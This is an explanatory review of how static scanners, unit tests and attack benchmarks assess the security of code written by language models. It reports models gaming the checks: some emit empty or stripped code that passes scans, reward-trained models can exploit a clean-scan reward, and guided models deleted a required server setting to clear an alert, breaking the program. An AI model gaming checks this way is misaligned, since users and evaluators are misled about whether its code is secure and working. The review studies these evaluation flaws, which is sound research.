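Another of their examples is a clearer flaw, a function that copies a spreadsheet by putting two file names into a shell command and passing it to `os.system`. An attacker could use a crafted file name to add another command. Python's ordinary file-copying functions avoid this risk.

The backup script was not in the hand-checked sample, so it doesn't show how many of those 42 labels are doubtful. But even if 10 of the 19 programs CodeQL missed were actually safe, CodeQL would still have found only 2 of the 11 vulnerable ones.

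### How false positives arise

CodeQL can only approximate what a program will do. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give an example from the OWASP Java Benchmark, a collection of small test programs with known labels. In simplified form, the code is:

```java
List<String> items = new ArrayList<>();
items.add("first");
items.add(userInput);
items.add("last");
items.remove(0);
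String chosen = items.get(1);
```

After the program removes the first item, `userInput` is at position 0 and "last" is at position 1, so `chosen` is always "last", whatever the user types. The program then puts `chosen` into an SQL command, and CodeQL reports SQL injection. CodeQL tracks untrusted data into the list and a value from the list into the database, but it does not determine which item the program retrieves.

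In the OWASP tests, 525 (27%) of the 1,974 programs that CodeQL flagged were safe. Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran CodeQL on old versions of seven open-source Java projects and classed 35 (60%) of its 58 alerts as false. Two projects accounted for 29 of those 35. The team labelled alerts by comparing them with the fix for a known vulnerability, so an alert about a real but unrelated flaw could count as false. Neither percentage is a good estimate for model-written code, because precision depends heavily on what share of the programs are vulnerable.

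### The case for using CodeQL anyway

CodeQL's automation is most useful in large experiments, where it can also apply the same rules to every model. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make models write safer code by changing a small part of their weights. The main experiments compared five versions of each of six models. With 53 prompts, 25 completions per prompt, three randomness settings and ten repetitions, that design calls for about 1.2 million completions before duplicates and invalid code are removed, which is more than any research team could read.

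Sun and colleagues describe CodeQL's result as a proxy for security rather than a guarantee. Of the 41 queries they used, 29 were official and 12 were written for particular scenarios in earlier benchmarks. Earlier researchers had inspected the queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to the CodeQL team, which fixed both.

The study also includes a manual check of 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL's label was right for 37. One of the 20 flagged programs was safe, and two of the 20 unflagged programs were vulnerable. The safe program was C code that printed a number between 0 and 1, with two decimal places, into a 100-character buffer, and CodeQL warned of an overflow that could not happen. The two vulnerable programs that CodeQL missed requested memory and used it without checking whether the request had succeeded.

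From these counts, the paper reports a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%. That recall is too high for the full set of programs, because the sample contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs, while CodeQL flagged only about 30% of the unmodified models' programs for the weaknesses that the edits targeted. Out of 1,000 such programs, the sample's error rates imply 285 vulnerable programs among the 300 flagged and 70 among the 700 unflagged, for a recall of 285/355, or 80%. Because the sample has only 20 unflagged programs, the true recall could be below 60%.

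Even so, CodeQL did much better here than in the other two studies. The prompts were complete enough to compile, and the queries, 12 of them written for specific scenarios, matched the weaknesses being tested. A CodeQL score is most trustworthy under these conditions.

Applying the same CodeQL rules to every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the rules can have different error rates on different models' code, as the two imaginary models above show. Sun and colleagues compare methods, and their comparisons are sound only if CodeQL's errors are similar for each method. A check of 40 programs is too small to establish that. They also used a benchmark that adds a second scanner, SonarQube, and tests whether the code works. Their method did best there too, which makes it less likely that the result is due to CodeQL's errors.

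### Language models as reviewers of alerts

A language model can remove many of CodeQL's false positives. Iranmanesh and colleagues gave models each alert with the path of the untrusted data, the surrounding code and a short guide to the type of weakness. In the seven Java projects, GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false alerts and kept all 23 true ones, which raised precision from 40% to 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept every true alert but dismissed only 8 of the false ones, although it had been among the best models on the OWASP tests.

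Reviewing alerts doesn't find the vulnerable programs that CodeQL missed. If a reviewer as good as GPT-5 removed 91% of the false positives in Firouzi and Ghafari's test without removing any true alerts, *f* would fall from 0.11 to about 0.01, but *R* would stay at 0.34. A true gap of 10 points between models would then appear as 3.3 points instead of 2.3.

The reviewing model also needs the right context. Kosman (2025), in *Flaw And Order*, a talk for the security company CyberArk, describes an alert about C code that copies data according to the size of the source rather than the destination. The copy is safe because another function limits the input to 16 characters and the destination has room for 17, including the terminating zero, but the copying line alone doesn't show this. Kosman's system retrieves the missing code and makes the model answer questions about the size of each buffer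 before it decides whether the alert is real. On large C projects, this cut four types of alert by 50% to 91%, though those figures don't show how many of the dismissed alerts were real. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* also partly credits strict, well-defined criteria for GitHub's success in reviewing CodeQL alerts with language models.

A model has to read the code itself to find what CodeQL missed, and this creates new false positives. De Rosa (2026), in *A Hybrid Multi-Agent Architecture for Enhancing CodeQL Static Analysis*, tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 26 Python files from real projects, each with a known vulnerability. CodeQL found the known weakness in 3 files and the agent in 20. The agent also reported 64 weaknesses that did not match the known ones, compared with 31 for CodeQL. Some of these may have been real, or broader names for the same flaw. Because every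 file was vulnerable, the test can't measure how often the agent would flag a safe program.

A second agent tried to explain what CodeQL's queries lacked. It listed Flask's `request.args` among the missing sources for SQL injection, but CodeQL already treats `request.args` as a source.

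## Why a clean scan may not mean secure, working code

An empty function contains no SQL injection, so CodeQL correctly raises no alert, and a score based only on alerts counts the function as a success. The SVEN and SafeCoder papers did check that their models could still program, but they ran unit tests on answers to a separate set of prompts. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

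Separate scores for security and function don't show how many programs are both secure and working. Even when both scores come from the same set of programs, if 60% pass the scan and 60% work, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### Programs that became "secure" by losing code

Dai and colleagues, who ran scanners and unit tests on the same programs, give an example in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was asked for code that creates files containing random numbers. Its first answer passed every test but built file paths from outside input without checking them. The team then applied a method that steers the model away from insecure code as it writes. The new answer contained only the import lines and an empty function, so it would pass any security scan.

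The team inspected such cases by hand for this model. Its original answers to BigCodeBench included 146 programs that worked but were insecure, a total implied by the paper's percentages. SVEN produced clean but broken code for 69 of these 146 tasks, and PromSec did so for 63. The vulnerable code was missing in 52 of the 69 SVEN cases (75%) and 58 of the 63 PromSec cases (92%). Most of the other broken programs lacked imports, ignored the instructions or consisted of junk, such as the word "task" repeated.

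SVEN also broke 59% of the programs that had been both secure and working, and PromSec broke 70%. This damage doesn't show up in a security rate, because the programs passed the scan both before and after.

Scoring code on security and function together can reverse a result. When PromSec rewrote the prompts for GPT-3.5, the share of programs that passed Bandit rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed both the tests and all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

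The same problem arises in training, where a model rewarded whenever a checker finds no vulnerability can easily earn the reward by writing empty code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a partial defence, in which the reward also depends on how closely the new program matches the original model's answer in length and syntactic structure. This avoids having to write unit tests for every training prompt, but a program can resemble a working one and still fail.

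### Separating broken code from missed flaws

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests for both functionality and security. The table shows their results for unaltered prompts, as percentages of all the programs each method should have produced.

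| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL raises no alert | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Runs but fails a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program produced (derived) | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

The paper's text at one point gives 54.6% as CodeQL's figure for SafeCoder, but the results table gives it as Bandit's. The paper also reports that 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5% of the programs passed both scanners, a review by GPT-4o and the unit tests. These figures can't be right, because they are higher than the shares that passed the unit tests.

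The overestimate comes from dividing CodeQL's rate by the unit test rate, which for PromSec gives 98.5/13.3, or 7.4. The unit test rate measures function as well as security, while CodeQL's rate measures only security. Much of the difference comes from programs that don't run, and CodeQL doesn't check whether a program runs. In one case, PromSec's code crashed because it called a `get` method that the request object did not have. CodeQL correctly found no vulnerability in that code.

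The comparison is fairer without the programs that don't run. Of PromSec's remaining programs, 33% passed the tests. CodeQL could have passed at most all of them, so it overestimated by at most a factor of three. The same calculation gives limits of about 6 for SVEN and 12 for SafeCoder. Even these limits are generous, because a program that runs but fails the tests may have a security flaw, a wrong answer or both, and the tables don't separate these cases.

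Faulty tests may also cause some failures. One task is to write a function that decodes a login token and loads it with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. This is dangerous because loading a malicious pickle can run an attacker's code. The test in the paper's appendix supplies a token in JSON instead, so a function that followed the instructions would fail. For a tampered token, the test requires the function to return a sentence saying that an exception was raised, so a function that actually raised one would also fail.

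*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of missed flaws. The study used part of the same benchmark but ran its functional and security tests separately. Over three runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 347 programs that passed the functional tests. About 215 of them failed a security test, and Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 9 of those 215. Flawed tests may account for some of the failures, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The experiment did not include CodeQL, which could have flagged more or fewer.

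### When the scanner also guides the model

A model can revise its code in response to a scanner's alerts. If the same scanner then scores the result, the score may improve more than the code's security does, as with SafeCoder and PromSec.

Lunghi and colleagues measured this effect with Semgrep and Bandit. They ruled out CodeQL because two of their methods run the scanner after every line, and building CodeQL's database takes too long for that. In one of these, Steering, a Semgrep alert stops the model. The system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. In another method, FDSP, the model completes the program first, then proposes several fixes based on the scanner's report and applies them.

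The main test used RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the code written for them. GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and, independently of the scanners, whether it was secure. The table shows four of the comparisons, with FDSP using Bandit.

| Model and method | Works, no alerts | Works, judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
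| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, FDSP | 10.0% → 53.9% | 52.5% → 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Steering | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, FDSP | 19.2% → 47.0% | 34.7% → 30.6% |

Across four scanner-guided methods and three models, the share of working programs without alerts rose by a statistically significant amount in all 12 comparisons. The share that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two, the two DeepSeek rows above. It fell in seven, though none of those falls was significant.

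Hidden vulnerabilities explain only part of the difference. Before any guidance, at least 42.5% of DeepSeek's programs worked and were rated secure by the judge but still had an alert. Removing those alerts could not make the programs safer. Other programs stopped working when the model changed them to try to clear an alert. In about 9% to 12% of the cases where an alert interrupted Steering on RiskyPy, the alert disappeared and the program still worked but remained insecure. Some of those programs may have had a second, unrelated flaw.

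The judge is also imperfect. On the security of 50 programs, it agreed with one human expert 74% of the time and with another 72%, while the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. As with CodeQL, labelling errors make real differences look smaller, so the ten comparisons without a significant gain don't prove that guidance had no effect.

There is less evidence about CodeQL in the same role. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), models tried to repair their own code using CodeQL's messages about it. Repairs tended to be better when GPT-4o first rewrote the message to explain the risk and the necessary change. Like repairs guided by Semgrep, these need a check that doesn't depend on the tool that guided them.

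SafeCoder comes closer to a test, since CodeQL helped select its training data. When Dai and colleagues applied SafeCoder to the Mistral model, Bandit rated its BigCodeBench answers as less secure than plain Mistral's. These tasks also differed from the ones on which SafeCoder had done well, so the result doesn't isolate CodeQL's influence. A better experiment would use both CodeQL and real attacks to score the programs a model writes before and after training.

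### CodeGuard+ and secure-pass@k

The simplest improvement is to keep the scanner and add unit tests. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark with 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs. A program succeeds only if it passes both its unit tests and the scan. Sun and colleagues used this benchmark as a second check on their CodeQL results. Some later papers also use the name CodeGuard+ for the 2024 paper's method of steering a model, which produced the empty function above.

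The resulting score is secure-pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a prompt is both working and free of alerts. If a model writes *n* programs for a prompt and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is:

**secure-pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)**

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the benchmark averages the result over all prompts. If 2 of 10 programs succeed, secure-pass@1 is 20% and secure-pass@5 is 78%. The higher score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs succeeds. Secure-pass@1 is the relevant score for a developer who takes the first answer.

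Dai and colleagues consider the measure too strict, since a program that fails one test out of ten may need only a small repair. Their alternative, SAFE, gives alert-free programs partial credit, so one that passes half its tests gets 38% of a point. But the missing half may be where the risky operation belongs, so a program can still gain credit by leaving that operation out.

Neither measure corrects for the scanner's mistakes. Working code with a flaw that CodeQL misses still counts as a success, and in the test by Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL found only about a third of the vulnerable programs.

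### CWEval and the outcome of an attack

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scanner with tests that run the code. It has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWEs. Each task describes a function that involves some risk, such as redirecting a user to an address the user supplied, but doesn't mention security. One group of tests checks that the function works, and another checks how it handles hostile input.

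The tests vary with the weakness. For code that an attacker could slow to a halt, a test sets a time limit. For C code that might read outside a buffer, the benchmark compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory access while the program runs. For SQL injection, a test checks whether the data has changed.

A common problem with static rules is that their results depend on how the code is written. One CodeQL query for faulty URL checks looks for particular string operations, such as Python's `startswith`. Peng and colleagues show two insecure checks that the query misses because they are written slightly differently, and a secure one that it flags. A test can avoid this problem by passing `https://example.com@evil.com` to the function and recording whether it accepts the URL, however the check is written.

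Each task also comes with at least two reference solutions, including a secure one that passes every test and an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. These show that the task is possible, that a working answer can be insecure, and that the tests can distinguish secure code from insecure code. A similar check might have exposed the faulty pickle test.

Gains measured with a static scanner can be real, and researchers can check them with CWEval. *RESCUE* (2025) reports such a check for a method that retrieves security knowledge while a model writes code. For all three models tested, the method still beat both the unaided model and a rival method on CWEval's Python, C and C++ tasks.

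CWEval results are also more current than those from the studies of SVEN and PromSec, which used small or old models. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 380,800 programs from 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all seven model families, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first did, but some of the working code was still insecure. Most models still failed on log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries, and the newest proprietary models did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer errors.

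### BaxBench and attacks on a running server

CWEval tests single functions, but many vulnerabilities appear only in a complete application. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 descriptions of web backends with 14 frameworks to make 392 tasks. The model writes the application, and the benchmark runs it in an isolated container. Functional tests send ordinary requests to the server, and then attack scripts try to exploit it. The benchmark also searches the container's files for unencrypted passwords and traces left by successful attacks. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeed against around half of the applications that pass the functional tests.

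A failed attack can be as misleading as a clean scan. BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets requests in from outside the container. Semgrep has a rule against this setting. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alert to their models through Steering, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Neither the functional tests nor the attacks could then reach the server. The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on 84 Python tasks show the effect:

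| Method | Successfully attacked | Works | Works and resists attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 32.1% | 65.9% | 38.9% |
| Steering | 22.2% | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Judged by attacks alone, FDSP produced perfect security. Almost none of its servers worked.

### What tests and attacks miss

Someone has to write a test for every task, which is why these benchmarks are small. Dai and colleagues avoided some of this work by having a language model propose inputs for about 1,200 tasks and recording what the reference solutions returned. GPT-4o passed all the tests on 9% of those tasks, compared with 60% on BigCodeBench. The team attributes the low score to the difficulty of the tasks, but tests made this way can also reject a valid answer that differs from the reference.

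A test attack also reveals only the flaws it targets. Suppose a function should read files from only one folder, and a test requests `../secret.txt`. A function that rejects any name containing `..` passes the test. But if it then joins the folder and the file name with Python's `os.path.join`, a request for `/etc/passwd` still reaches a file outside the folder, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part is an absolute path. CodeQL can trace the untrusted name to the file operation without having to guess a file name that exposes the flaw.

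In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python files with Bandit and Semgrep, again not CodeQL, and 654 files had no alerts. An agent running GPT-5.4-nano then proposed 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of the clean files. A second agent, running the same model, wrote attacks and ran them in a container. It confirmed weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654. With partial successes, the total is 95 files, or 14.5%.

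These figures don't estimate how often model-written code with a clean scan is vulnerable. RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code, supplied 88% of the confirmed weaknesses. In SecurityEval, which is closer to an ordinary coding benchmark, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. No human expert checked the results, and a model may too readily confirm weaknesses that it flagged itself. The agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of two weaknesses involving predictable random numbers, where showing that the program used an ordinary random number generator may have been enough.

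The true number could also be higher. The agent never attacked the 419 clean files in which the model had suspected nothing, and the containers had no network access, which ruled out some attacks. More than half of the suspected weaknesses produced no successful attack, but that doesn't show they were harmless. The two agents ran for about 29 hours and used about 96 million tokens, while the static scans of all 1,355 files took 77 seconds.
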